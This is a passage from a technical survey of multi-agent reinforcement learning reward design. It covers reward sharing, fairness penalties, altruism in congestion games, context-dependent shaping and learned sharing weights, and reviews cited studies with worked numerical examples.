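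To check the estimates, Willis and colleagues trained new groups from agents that had learned the game without other players. Selfish agents again failed to cooperate. Agents trained at s\* and agents with a pure team reward both learned to cooperate, and the agents at s\* did best in both games. The researchers suggest that a stronger individual reward makes it easier for an agent to learn which of its actions helped, and may prevent the lazy agents that team rewards can produce. Agents trained with slightly more self-interest than at s\* also learned to cooperate, but more slowly. The estimates therefore apply to groups that have already learned to be selfish, and other groups may need less reward sharing to cooperate.

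Even with reward sharing, the best groups in Commons Harvest collected fewer apples than a single trained agent playing alone. With a team reward, all seven agents would have earned more if six of them had waited in an empty corner, but agents that learn independently didn't discover this.

Willis and colleagues then used the trained policies to test whether each game was a social dilemma. They treated agents trained at s = 1 as defectors and agents trained at s\* as cooperators, and measured both groups' rewards over 225 episodes for every possible mix. In Commons Harvest, the defectors typically took the last apple in a patch, while the cooperators left it. Each additional cooperator raised the total reward. In Clean Up, both kinds of agent cleaned the river, but the cooperators started at a lower level of pollution. The total reward rose sharply with the second cooperator, because two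 agents must clean at once to reduce the pollution.

Externality Mushrooms, where selfish agents already did best by eating green mushrooms, failed the test. The researchers used agents from the gradual training as cooperators and agents trained together from the start as defectors, and the group's total reward was highest with one defector. The game also has blue mushrooms, which give a reward of 3 split among everyone except the eater. With a team reward, eating a blue mushroom is worth three times as much as eating a red one, yet the total fell slightly as the agents shared more. Willis and colleagues think that sharing rewards made it harder for agents to learn the selfish strategy, which in this game was also good for the group.

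### Preferences about how rewards are divided

Earlier work gave agents a preference about how rewards are divided. In psychology, a person's social value orientation describes how they like to divide resources between themselves and others. As *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) explains, competitive people want to be ahead of others, prosocial people want the highest total, and altruistic people want the most for others.

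McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, expressed this preference as an angle:

actual angle = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)

training reward = r_i − m × |target angle − actual angle|

The constant m sets the strength of the preference. The target angle is 0° if the agent should get all the reward, 45° if it should get as much as the others do on average, and 90° if the others should get everything. If an agent with a target of 45° earns 4 while the others average 2, the actual angle is 27°, and the agent is penalized for the 18° difference. The penalty is the same if it earns 2 and the others average 4. Unlike reward exchange, this rule can therefore make an agent worse off when the others gain.

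McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, drawing five at a time to play Clean Up or a version of Commons Harvest. In some populations all agents had the same target, and in others the targets varied around an average. The table gives the total reward and an equality score, which is 1 if all agents earn the same and 0 if one agent earns everything.

| Targets in the population | Harvest: total | Harvest: equality | Clean Up: total | Clean Up: equality |
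|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Varied, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The pure altruists earned a high total in the harvest game, but a few of them received most of it. Every altruist preferred that the others get the reward, but some still had to collect it, so most specialised in helping while a minority specialised in picking apples, against their preference. In the varied populations, the reward was spread more evenly because agents with lower targets were more willing to take it.

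McKee and colleagues chose m by testing values on populations of pure altruists and keeping the one with the highest total reward. This favours the altruists in the comparison and may partly explain why the 45° populations did so badly. It also makes the Clean Up result more convincing, since the varied populations earned over three times as much as the altruists even though m was tuned for the altruists. A fixed weight can differ between agents, and in Clean Up populations earned more when it did.

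Hughes and colleagues had earlier used inequity aversion, a model of human behaviour by the economists Fehr and Schmidt. Their fairness penalty has separate weights for envy (a) and guilt (b):

training reward = r_i − a/(n − 1) × Σ max(r_j − r_i, 0) − b/(n − 1) × Σ max(r_i − r_j, 0)

Both sums run over the other agents. For an agent that is ahead of everyone, the formula simplifies to (1 − b) · r_i plus b times the others' average, which is reward exchange with s = 1 − b. For an agent that is behind everyone, it becomes (1 + a) · r_i minus a times the others' average, so the agent gains when the others lose.

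In a long game, agents collect rewards at different moments, so comparing them step by step would make little sense. Hughes and colleagues therefore compare running totals in which older rewards fade:

e_j(t) = γλ · e_j(t − 1) + r_j(t)

The constant λ and the discount factor γ set how quickly the running totals of reward fade, which makes the weights a and b hard to compare with s. The paper's strongest results used a = 5 and b = 0.05. Even a guilt weight of 0.05 can have a large effect, because each apple stays in the running total for many steps and adds to the penalty at every one. If γλ were 0.95, an apple would count 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 times over, and its penalties would add up to about 1, as much as the reward for the apple itself.

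Guilt helped mainly in Clean Up, and envy helped in the harvest game. In Clean Up, two agents in each group of five guilty agents learned to clean consistently, while envy did not help. A guilty agent can reduce its penalty by cleaning, because cleaning makes apples grow for the others. In the harvest game, guilt helped only a little, but a single envious agent among five was enough to protect the apples. Agents in both games can fire a beam that takes 1 from their own reward and 50 from the target's, and the envious agent fired it at those who took too many apples. The group lost a large amount of reward to these penalties.

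When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalties, the benefit disappeared, which supports their view that the penalties help agents connect defection with its later consequences. Guilt worked only when most of the group felt it, because selfish partners could exploit the guilty agents, as they can exploit any agent that gives generous weight to the group's reward.

### When individual preferences help the team

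In a social dilemma, own reward is the source of the trouble and the group reward is the remedy. Durugkar, Liebman and Stone (2020), in *Balancing Individual Preferences and Shared Objectives in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, studied teams for which the shared task is the only real goal. Each agent also has a preferred way of working, like a musician in an ensemble with their own taste. Its mixed reward is

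(1 − w_k) × (reward for agent k's preferred behaviour) + w_k × (shared task reward)

The reward for preferred behaviour comes from an imitation-learning method, which infers it from recordings of the policy that the agent likes to follow.

A team can reach its best result without ignoring these preferences. Suppose an agent could deviate from the best joint plan, raising its preference reward by 2 and lowering the team's task reward by 3. It will stick to the plan if 2(1 − w_k) is less than 3w_k, that is, if w_k is above 0.4. In general, w_k must exceed the preference gain divided by the sum of the preference gain and the task loss. If every agent's weight satisfies this for every possible deviation, the best plan is an equilibrium, though there may be others.

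This analysis implies that preferences at best do no harm, but they helped in the experiments. In one task, four predators had to surround a prey on all four sides on a 10-by-10 grid. After 34 trial runs, an automatic search found weights on the shared task of 0.15, 0.09, 0.19 and 0.35. With these weights, the predators caught the prey in 17.7 steps on average, less than half as many as with the strongest baseline. In another task, four agents each played one note at a time and had to form valid chords, which make up 48 of the 20,736 possible combinations. The best weights were 0.98, 0.69, 0.95 and 0.49, and the team scored more than three times as high as a team trained on the task reward alone.

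The likely reason is that the preferences contained information about the task. Three of the four preferred policies for the predators could already catch the prey, so a reward for imitating them guided the agents at every step, whereas the task reward came only at the end. The individual reward would then be a learning aid, like a good potential. But this explanation is incomplete, because an intermediate weight also beat a pure task reward when the preference was for random moves, even though these teams did worse overall. Durugkar and colleagues do not explain the gap between their theory and their results.

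The best weights differed greatly between the two tasks and between agents on the same team, so a designer can't assume that a weight that worked for one task or agent will work for another.

### Weights depend on the scale of the rewards

The effect of a weight depends on the size of the rewards it multiplies. In reward exchange, however, s\* stays the same if all the agents' rewards double, because the gains and losses from defecting double too.

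A bonus of fixed size, unlike a fixed weight, has to be adjusted when the scale of the task's rewards changes. Suppose the designer gives an agent a bonus of 2.5 for cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma with rewards of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Defecting gains an agent at most 2, so the bonus is large enough to make cooperating the better choice. If the task's rewards double, defecting gains up to 4, and an agent can again gain by defecting. If the rewards shrink to a tenth, the bonus is five times the largest reward in the task.

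*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem for agents that give one another incentives. Adding a constant to all rewards does not, in theory, change the incentive needed for cooperation, but multiplying the rewards changes it in proportion. If the rewards grow gradually, any fixed incentive eventually becomes too small. Many training programs rescale returns to keep learning stable. This makes learning independent of the units, but it does not correct the ratio between incentive and reward, and defecting still earns more reward than cooperating.

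In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with constant rewards, two existing incentive methods, LIO and MATE, sustained cooperation. When the rewards grew steadily, cooperation declined under both methods, but Altmann and colleagues' own method, DRIVE, sustained it. In DRIVE, an agent that does at least as well as it expected sends a request to its partner, and the two exchange the difference between their rewards. Once learning has settled, this exchange swaps the rewards of a lone defector and its cooperating partner. With rewards of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator 5, so cooperating is better whatever the partner does. The amount exchanged is a difference between rewards, so it grows as they grow.

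Social value orientation is also sensitive to scale. When all rewards double, the angle between own and others' rewards stays the same, so the penalty does too and becomes half as large relative to the agent's own reward. The designer then has to adjust the penalty's weight, m. McKee and colleagues used different values even for their two apple games, 0.2 for the harvest game and 0.1 for Clean Up.

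Unequal reward scales cause a more serious problem, which also affects reward exchange. Willis and colleagues take a prisoner's dilemma with rewards of 4, 3, 1 and 0 and multiply one player's rewards by 3. Mutual cooperation then gives 9 and 3, a total of 12. If the player with the larger rewards exploits the other, the rewards are 12 and 0, which is the same total. Self-interest must therefore fall from 0.75 to 0.5, where the two players share all rewards equally, and even then the player with the larger rewards is indifferent between cooperating and defecting.

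With a factor of 4, exploitation yields a total of 16 and mutual cooperation only 15. A pure team reward would then train the second agent to let itself be exploited. This may be what the designer wants if the factor reflects a real difference, such as a delivery that is worth four times as much. But if the factor arises because one agent's reward is measured in cents and the other's in larger coins, exploitation has the higher total only because of the choice of units.

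### Compromises that no weight selects

Even with well-chosen units, a weighted sum cannot select every reasonable outcome. Suppose two agents can together achieve rewards of (10, 0), (0, 10) or (4, 4). With weight v on the first agent's reward and 1 − v on the second's, the three outcomes score 10v, 10 − 10v and 4. One of the first two scores is always at least 5, so no value of v selects (4, 4).

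The designer may still prefer (4, 4), since it is the only outcome in which both agents get something, but no value of v will select it. As v passes 0.5, the best outcome switches directly from (0, 10) to (10, 0). If the compromise were (6, 6), any v between 0.4 and 0.6 would select it. A weighted sum selects a compromise only if it lies above the straight line between the two extremes, which here passes through (5, 5).

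If only average rewards matter, it is not a problem that the weighted sum rules out the compromise (4, 4). The agents can do better by tossing a coin between (10, 0) and (0, 10), which gives each of them 5 on average. Taking turns over many rounds gives the same averages.

This requires the agents to follow the same coin or schedule, because with separate coins they could attempt different outcomes. Someone also has to set the odds. At v = 0.5 the two extremes score equally, so the reward does not favor choosing each half the time, and a learner may settle on one.

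A coin toss also fails when each outcome has to be acceptable, as in a one-time negotiation, because one agent will get nothing. The designer then needs a rule other than a weighted sum. Multiplying the rewards gives 16 for the compromise and 0 for either extreme. The fairness penalty can also work. With envy weight a and guilt weight b, the two agents' training rewards at an extreme add up to 10 − 10(a + b), which is less than the compromise's total of 8 when a + b exceeds 0.2.

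### Bad equilibria under full sharing

It seems natural that agents who care more about the group should do better as a group. Research on congestion games shows that this is not always true. In these games, each agent chooses a set of resources, such as roads, and a resource becomes slower as more agents use it. An agent with altruism level α tries to minimise

(1 − α) × own cost + α × total cost of all agents

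An agent weights its own cost by 1 and each other agent's cost by α, so an agent with α = 0 is selfish and α = 1 gives a pure team reward. In terms of reward exchange, this is equivalent to each agent keeping a share s = 1/(1 + (n − 1)α) of its own reward, where n is the number of agents.

The price of anarchy is the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. For games in which delays grow linearly with the number of users and all agents are equally altruistic, Caragiannis and colleagues proved in 2010 that it is at most

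(5 + 4α)/(2 + α)

This bound is written in the notation of Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011). *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* showed that it also holds for a broader class of equilibria, including those in which agents randomise. The bound rises from 2.5 for selfish agents to 2.8 at α = 0.5 and 3 for fully altruistic agents, so the worst equilibrium can be worse among altruists.

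Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2014), in *Altruism and Its Impact on the Price of Anarchy*, give an example that reaches the bound. In the fully altruistic case, three drivers share three main roads and three side roads. The delay on a main road is twice its number of users, and the delay on a side road equals its number of users. Each driver can take either a direct route, with one main road and one side road that are on nobody else's direct route, or a detour over the other two main roads and a different side road.

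If all three drivers take their direct routes, each has a delay of 2 + 1 = 3, and the total is 9. If all take their detours, every main road carries two drivers, so each driver has a delay of 4 + 4 + 1 = 9. The total is then 27, three times the minimum.

Suppose everyone is on a detour and one driver considers switching to the direct route. Switching would cut that driver's delay from 9 to 8 but raise another driver's from 9 to 10. A selfish driver would switch, but a fully altruistic driver has no reason to, because the total delay stays at 27. Everyone taking a detour is therefore an equilibrium for altruists but not for selfish drivers.

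When agents fully share rewards, each one maximises the total but still controls only its own choice. The best joint plan is always an equilibrium, and so is any other plan that no single agent can improve alone. Altruism can add bad equilibria because it removes some of the selfish incentives that would have led agents to deviate from them.

This matters more for learning agents when the bad equilibrium is stable. In the example, the first driver is indifferent and might switch by chance while exploring. If the second driver then switches, the total falls to 21, and if the third does too, it falls to 9. Chen and colleagues cite a result by Milchtaich that altruists can end up worse off as a group than selfish agents, but only at unstable equilibria. The bound describes the worst case and doesn't predict what a trained group will usually do.

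The effect also varies with the type of game, as Chen and colleagues' bounds show. Each number is a ratio to the best possible total, so 1 is ideal.

| Game | Equilibrium | Selfish (α = 0) | Fully altruistic (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congestion with linear delays | Worst | 2.5 | 3 |
| Congestion with linear delays | Best | at most 2 | 1 |
| Each agent picks one machine from the same set | Worst, without randomising | 1.33 | 1 |
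| Traffic as a continuous flow, linear delays | Worst | 1.33 | 1 |
| Agents split the fixed cost of what they use | Worst | number of agents | no limit |

In ordinary congestion games, as agents become more altruistic, the guarantee for the best equilibrium improves but the guarantee for the worst equilibrium weakens. Sharing more reward therefore makes the result depend more on which equilibrium the agents learn.

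Sharing can also leave agents unable to agree on who should do what. Willis and colleagues describe a three-player game in which the total reward is 6 if everyone cooperates, 7 if exactly one player defects, 5 if two defect and 0 if all three do. With reward exchange at s = 0.6, each of the three arrangements with a single defector is an equilibrium. The defector ends up with 3 and the cooperators with 2 each, so every player would like to be the defector. Equal exchange treats the players identically, so it doesn't determine which one defects. The designer has to pick the defector in advance and set unequal transfers that make this arrangement best for everyone. Each player can then keep only 3/11 of its own reward, less than the third it would keep under full equal sharing.

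## Rewards that change with the situation

A fixed weighting of individual and group rewards applies at every step, even when an agent is too far from the others to help or harm them. Warehouse vehicles, for example, mostly get in each other's way at the entrances to corridors. A context-aware rule can reward coordination only where it matters, but it needs a reliable way to recognise such places. It also gives agents an incentive to seek out situations with higher rewards.

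### Detecting when another agent matters

In *Context-sensitive reward shaping for sparse interaction multi-agent systems*, De Hauwere, Devlin and colleagues (2016) tested such a rule on two agents that must reach the same cell of a grid. The reward is highest if Agent 1 arrives first. In a small map, Grid game 2, that order gives 20 and the wrong order gives at most 10. In a larger map, TunnelToGoal, the figures are 600 and 300. The penalty for a collision is 10. At the start, neither agent has any information that the other one matters.

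Each agent first learns using only its own position. For each position, the program records the reward the agent collects from there to the end of the episode, and groups these returns by where the other agent was. A Friedman test then checks whether the groups differ by more than chance would explain. If Agent 2 usually does well from the tunnel entrance when Agent 1 is ahead of it and badly when Agent 1 is behind, the test would detect the difference, and Agent 2 would from then on use both positions to choose its actions there. Because the test uses returns up to the end of the episode, it can detect problems whose effects appear many steps later.

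An agent acting alone gets a shaping potential that rises with each landmark it reaches on a planned route to the goal. When the agents have to coordinate, Agent 1 keeps this potential, while Agent 2 gets an incentive not to move closer to Agent 1, so that Agent 1 can go first.

De Hauwere and colleagues compared this with no shaping and with "simple shaping", which always guides both agents to the goal. The table gives per-episode averages over the last 100 of 10,000 episodes, across 20 runs.

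| Map and measure | No shaping | Simple shaping | Context shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| TunnelToGoal: reward | 217.8 | 255.6 | 276.7 |
| TunnelToGoal: steps | 30.0 | 12.2 | 15.8 |
| TunnelToGoal: collisions | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Grid game 2: reward | 12.96 | 14.05 | 14.25 |
| Grid game 2: steps | 21.1 | 11.7 | 15.5 |
| Grid game 2: collisions | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.16 |

In TunnelToGoal, context shaping earned 8% more than simple shaping but took 3.6 more steps, probably because Agent 2 sometimes has to wait or make a detour. About two thirds of context shaping's gain over no shaping came from guidance to the goal, which simple shaping also provides. The average rewards are all below the 300 available for arriving in the wrong order. The paper doesn't explain this, so the rewards don't show how often the agents got the order right. In Grid game 2, context shaping earned only 1.4% more than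 simple shaping, and this difference could be due to chance because the results include no measure of spread between runs.

When the researchers used the coordination shaping alone, the agents never reached the goal. The shaping penalised Agent 2 for approaching in the wrong order before it had learned that the goal was worth reaching. Agent 2 instead learned to move as far from Agent 1 as possible, which earned it a small positive shaping reward. If the incentive was a proper potential, moving away was not Agent 2's best policy, but a potential that keeps an agent away from the goal can prevent it from learning this.

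De Hauwere and colleagues also simulated three aircraft that had to leave a sector of airspace in a set order. Context shaping again sped up learning, and the agents had to check one another's positions twice per episode instead of six times. However, the researchers derived the coordination shaping from the optimal solution, so the test shows that agents can use good advice about coordination, which a designer may not have for a new problem.

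### Whether switching preserves the equilibria

De Hauwere and colleagues state that their shaping leaves the game's equilibria unchanged, citing the 2011 theorem on potential-based shaping. That theorem assumes a potential that never changes, whereas their agents switch between potentials. A later theorem by Devlin and Kudenko covers potentials that vary over time, provided that the added reward has this form:

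F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

Here the agent arrives in state s at time t and in state s′ at time t′. When the agent leaves a state, the program must subtract the potential that state had when it arrived, even if the potential has changed since.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and an agent starts in state A, which has a potential of 2. It moves to B, which has a potential of 5, and then ends the episode. While the agent is in B, the designer lowers B's potential to 1.

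| Step | Score from arrival | Both ends scored with the new potential |
|---|---|---|
| A to B, before the change | 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5 | 2.5 |
| B to the end, after the change | 0 − 5 = −5 | 0 − 1 = −1 |
| Discounted total | 2.5 − 4.5 = −2 | 2.5 − 0.9 = 1.6 |

With the score from arrival, the total is −2 on every path, the negative of the starting potential. With the new potential at both ends, the total depends on where the agent was when the potential changed. An agent that waited in A for a step and then ended the episode would still get −2, which is 3.6 less than it would get by passing through B. The agent would therefore give up as much as 3.6 of task reward to be in B when the potential changes.

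Devlin and Kudenko tested the correct form of shaping with potentials that never converged. An agent in a maze got a random potential between 0 and 50 each time it entered a cell. It learned more slowly than without shaping, but still found the shortest route of 41 steps. In their two-agent game with a safe and a risky route, the agents never settled on a mismatch in 100 runs, even when the potentials favoured mismatching.

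The theorem covers switching between contexts too, if the program keeps each state's score from arrival until departure. But it is easy to program the switch differently, by applying the current context's potential to both ends of a step. Suppose Agent 2 acts alone outside a tunnel and has to coordinate at its entrance. The goal-seeking potential is 4 outside and 5 at the entrance, and the distance-keeping potential is 5 outside and 3 at the entrance. If each step uses the potential of the context in which it begins, the agent earns 0.9 × 5 − 4 = 0.5 for approaching and 0.9 × 5 − 3 = 1.5 for retreating. Repeating this forever is worth

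(0.5 + 0.9 × 1.5)/(1 − 0.81) = 9.7

With the score from arrival, the agent has a potential of 4 outside and 3 at the entrance. Approaching then gives a reward of −1.3, retreating gives 0.6, and the endless loop totals −4, again the negative of the starting potential.

De Hauwere and colleagues' claim about equilibria depends on how they scored steps between contexts, which they don't specify. Their route potential is also highest at the goal, so the program has to set it to zero when the episode ends.

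### Weights that follow the stage of training

Changing the weight between own and group reward changes the agents' incentives, so the theorem on changing potentials doesn't apply. An early large-scale example is OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in April 2019. Each team has five heroes, and OpenAI Five controlled each of its heroes with a copy of the same neural network. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) mixed each hero's own reward with the average of all five, giving the average a weight τ called team spirit.

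At τ = 0.3, a hero's self-interest weight is 0.76, and its own reward counts nearly 13 times as much as a teammate's. At τ = 0.8, it counts 2.25 times as much, and at τ = 1, all five heroes' rewards count equally.

Teammates in Dota 2 win or lose together, so the game is not a social dilemma within a team. A low τ was meant to give each hero clearer feedback on its own actions while it learned basic skills.

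In the original run, the engineers raised τ from 0.3 to 1.0 over ten months of training. In a second run, they raised it to 0.8 over a day or two, starting on day 13. This run reached the original's skill before a planned increase to 1.0.

The evidence for starting with a low τ is stronger than the evidence for the rest of the schedule. In short experiments with fixed values, τ = 0 worked best at first, but 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook it. By a skill rating of 150 to 175, learning was fastest at 0.5. OpenAI Five eventually reached a rating above 250, but Berner and colleagues only hypothesised that τ = 1 would be best late in training.

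They also scaled down rewards as a game went on, because heroes become much more powerful over time and late events would otherwise dominate the learning. The program multiplied every reward except the one for winning or losing by 0.6 for each ten minutes played, so a reward in minute 45 counted about a tenth as much as the same reward at the start.

Other methods adjust the weights automatically. *IReCa* (Hao, Nakisa and colleagues, 2024) uses "context-aware weights" to train an agent that cooks with a simulated human partner. The weights balance the task reward against two exploration rewards, rather than own reward against group reward, and they depend on how the average rewards have changed since the last round of training. The aim is to explore more when the task reward stops improving, but the formula gives a larger weight to a reward whose average has fallen. If the exploration rewards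 stay the same, the task reward's share of the total weight drops from 33% to 23% when the task reward doubles and rises to 58% when it halves. The formula therefore encourages exploration when the task is going well, the opposite of the aim. *IReCa* reports about 20% more reward than the strongest earlier methods, but the stated reason for adapting the weights can't explain that gain.

*JudgePanel* (2026) adapts reward weights for a simpler reason. Once every attempt scores about the same on one component of the reward, that component no longer helps the model learn, so any weight on it is wasted. The system trains a compact judge model on four reward components and gives more weight to those further from their targets. This worked better than fixed weights.

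The effect of adjusting reward weights depends on the objective used to adjust them. *From Debate to Equilibrium* (2025) adjusts the weights on agreement, task success and contribution in a team of language models. Each update reduces the squared difference between the agents' actual and expected rewards. This can make rewards more predictable without improving the team's answers.

### Learning how much to share with neighbours

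*Learning to Share in Multi-Agent RL* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2021) lets each agent decide at every step how to divide its reward between itself and its neighbours, which are usually the agents it affects most. The shares add up to 1, as in reward exchange.

Each agent has two policies. A high-level policy sets the shares based on the agent's surroundings and learns to raise the total reward. A low-level policy chooses the agent's actions, taking into account the shares the neighbours are offering, and learns to maximise the agent's reward after sharing. The two policies take turns learning, because changing the shares changes what the low-level policy should do.

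In a corridor version of the prisoner's dilemma, two agents can each walk to their own distant goal or race for one in the middle. Selfish agents raced and earned about 0.5 each on average. When agents learned how much reward to share, one started by giving all its reward to the other. The recipient then had nothing to gain by taking the middle goal from its partner, and the giver had no reward of its own to protect. Both learned to walk to their own goals. Agents with fixed shares also learned to cooperate, but more slowly.

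Yi and colleagues then tested larger groups. In a game called jungle, 20 agents look for 12 pieces of food. Eating gives a reward of 1, while attacking another agent gives the attacker 2 and the victim −4. In a traffic simulation, each agent controls the lights at one crossing and loses reward for every waiting vehicle. The table gives averages over five runs. The agents without sharing used the same algorithm for choosing actions as those with sharing.

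| Task and measure | No sharing | Fixed shares | Learned shares | Estimated limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jungle: reward per step | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| 36 crossings: red lights per vehicle at each crossing | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Shenzhen road network: same measure | 2.02 | 1.94 | 1.71 | 1.50 |

The agents at most crossings kept less of their own reward during the two rush hours, and the least during the heavier one. They had learned to share more in heavy traffic without a designer defining rush hour as a context. But the improvement may not come only from sharing incentives. Each low-level policy observes the shares its neighbours offer, so learned shares can also carry information about nearby traffic. Fixed shares can't, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement is due to better incentives rather than better communication.

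Peng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Simulate Self-Driven Particles System with Coordinated Policy Optimization*, used a related method, CoPO, for simulated vehicles. Each vehicle gets

training reward = cos(φ) × own reward + sin(φ) × average reward of vehicles within a set distance

At an angle φ of 0°, a vehicle's reward depends only on its own results, and at 90° it depends only on its neighbours' results. At a negative angle, the vehicle gains when its neighbours lose. The program draws the angles from a normal distribution and learns the mean and spread in two steps. It first updates the driving policy to increase the mixed reward. It then adjusts the mean and spread to increase the average reward of all vehicles, by calculating how slightly different angles would have changed the policy update and whether the resulting policy would have earned more.

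The set of vehicles that count as neighbours changes from moment to moment, but the angles don't respond to individual traffic situations. The table gives the percentage of vehicles that reached their destinations, averaged over eight runs for the main comparison.

| Scene | Own reward only | Fixed angles around 0° | Neighbours' reward only | CoPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundabout | 70.8 | 62.4 | 65.7 | 73.7 |
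| Intersection | 60.5 | 70.2 | 66.8 | 79.0 |
| Tollgate | 82.9 | 60.5 | 57.3 | 86.1 |
| Bottleneck | 72.4 | 71.3 | 71.6 | 79.7 |
| Parking lot | 61.1 | 59.1 | 6.3 | 65.0 |

When every vehicle learned only from the average reward of all vehicles, none reached its destination in any scene. Peng and colleagues attribute this to how hard it is to connect one vehicle's actions to such a broad average. CoPO uses the same average to adjust the angles, while the vehicles learn to drive from rewards more directly tied to their own actions.

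CoPO's gain over training each vehicle on its own reward is clearest at the intersection, where vehicles have to agree on who goes first. At the roundabout, the gain is smaller than the variation between runs. The comparison with fixed angles is also weaker than it looks, because half of those angles were negative and so slightly rewarded vehicles for their neighbours' losses. In an earlier test, Peng and colleagues found that success peaked at a particular positive angle. A fair comparison would use that angle throughout, which might remove part of CoPO's advantage.

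Distance is only a rough guide to which agents matter, since a vehicle on the other side of a barrier may be close but irrelevant. For each state an agent can be in, *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs* (2026) instead defines the set of agents that can affect what happens to that agent next.

### Changing the order of priorities

Some goals are hard to trade off with weights. A designer may want a robot to put people's safety first in a busy corridor, no matter how much time a risk would save. A lexicographic ordering expresses this by ranking the objectives, so a lower one matters only when the options are equally good on all those above it.

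*Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian, 2025) lets the ranking of objectives depend on the context. The paper's simulated taxi normally prioritizes a quick journey. It prioritizes comfort when it carries a passenger over potholes, and when it is on roads equipped for self-driving, it prioritizes staying on them. If a place belongs to several contexts, a ranking of the contexts determines which one applies.

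The method computes a separate policy for each context, as though that context covered the whole map, and then combines them. The combined policies can trap an agent in an endless loop. For example, a warehouse robot's policy for open areas may send it into a narrow corridor because that is the quickest route, while its policy for the corridor sends it back out to avoid the workers. The method therefore checks whether the agent can reach its goal from every state and, if it can't, recomputes the policies for lower-priority contexts while keeping the higher-priority ones fixed.

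Agents reached the goal in every trial with this repair, compared with 83% of warehouse trials, 95% of taxi trials and 88% of underwater robot trials without it.

These experiments involve one agent at a time. *Multi-Agent Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Rustagi, 2025) extends the approach to agents that do separate tasks but can cause harm together, as when several robots crowd an area full of people. The agents first plan their own tasks. A monitor then measures the joint harm, and the program estimates each agent's contribution by simulating what would have happened if that agent had acted differently. The agents plan again with penalties based on these estimates. Changing only the agents that contributed most was enough to reduce the harm considerably. Rustagi leaves for future work contexts that change over time or that agents can only partly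 observe.

### Misread contexts

Rustagi and colleagues also tested the agent without telling it the contexts. The program inferred them from ten recordings of an expert by checking which context's policy would have chosen the same actions. The underwater and warehouse robots still reached the goal in 97% and 96% of trials, but the taxi's success rate dropped from 100% to 63%, with large differences between trials. If the agent misidentifies a context, it uses the wrong priorities and possibly the wrong rewards.

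The check for traps missed this and reported no conflicts for the taxi, because it detects only states from which the goal is impossible to reach. A policy that reaches the goal one time in ten would pass. Designers therefore need to measure how often agents complete the task, as well as check the combined policy for dead ends.

Statistical detection also makes mistakes. A program that tests 100 positions at the 5% level will mark about five as important by chance, even if the other agent never matters. Delayed feedback adds to the problem. In TunnelToGoal, Agent 2 ended up with about 58 states to learn without shaping and 40 with context shaping, because the unshaped agent kept marking more places while it waited to learn whether it had coordinated correctly. Agents must also experience a problem before they can detect it. Collisions increased early in training and fell only after about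 1,000 episodes, which would be unacceptable for real vehicles.

Even a correctly detected context may not need its own reward. *Cooperative EV Charging Assignment Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines a bonus for spreading electric cars evenly across charging stations. The bonus gives stations that learn independently information about network load that they would otherwise lack. QMIX, a method that trains agents together, already uses this information and performed better without the bonus. The bonus pulled its learning towards a goal slightly different from the real one.

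### Weights that move while agents learn

Changing the weights gives agents a second moving target, so most of the methods change them slowly or at intervals. *JudgePanel* waits a set number of steps between updates so that the model can learn from the current weights. Berner and colleagues phased in changes to team spirit. They also found that a sudden change to the game itself could reduce the agents' skill. When they let the agents control an action that a script had handled, the agents used it badly at first, and all ten players adapted their strategies to games full of such mistakes. Introducing the action in a growing share of games avoided this loss.

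Slow changes don't help if the rule prevents a stable result. In the prisoner's dilemma with rewards of 5, 3, 1 and 0, agents cooperate when their self-interest weight is below 0.6. Suppose a trainer sets the weight to 0.5 until the agents cooperate in 90% of games, then raises it to 0.7 because the problem seems solved. Defecting now earns a higher reward than cooperating, so cooperation collapses, the trainer lowers the weight again, and the cycle repeats.

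A rule that reduces support after success works for skills, which agents keep once learned, but fails when cooperation depends on the support.

### Seeking out the context that pays more

Agents can often influence the situation that determines their rewards. Suppose two agents pick apples from the same patch, one faster than the other. The designer wants them to care about each other when apples are scarce, so they split the total reward equally then and keep their own rewards when apples are plentiful.

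| Apples | Fast agent picks | Slow agent picks | Fast agent's reward | Slow agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Scarce | 3.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |

The rule was supposed to protect the apples, but the slow agent earns twice as much when they are scarce. It therefore gains by overpicking to keep them scarce, even though the group's total falls from 6 to 4. If the agents shared equally in both contexts, each would get 3 when apples are plentiful and 2 when they are scarce, so neither would have this incentive.

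This problem is easy to miss because the rule looks reasonable within each context. The designer has to compare the rewards each agent receives across contexts, including any reward lost in moving from one to another. Basing the rule on something agents can't control, such as the time of day or the number of vehicles entering a road network, is safer than basing it on the length of a queue, because a traffic light can make its own queue longer.

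Rustagi and colleagues define contexts by features outside the agent's control, but their taxi can still choose its roads, and therefore which context it enters. Their planner doesn't exploit this because it computes each policy as though there were only one context. A learning agent that collects rewards across the whole journey would have a reason to seek out the contexts with higher rewards. A designer can check for this by comparing the time agents spend in each context with and without the context-dependent rule. If agents spend much more time in a context once the rule raises their rewards there, the rule may be creating the situation it was meant to respond to.

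## Keeping the two objectives apart during learning

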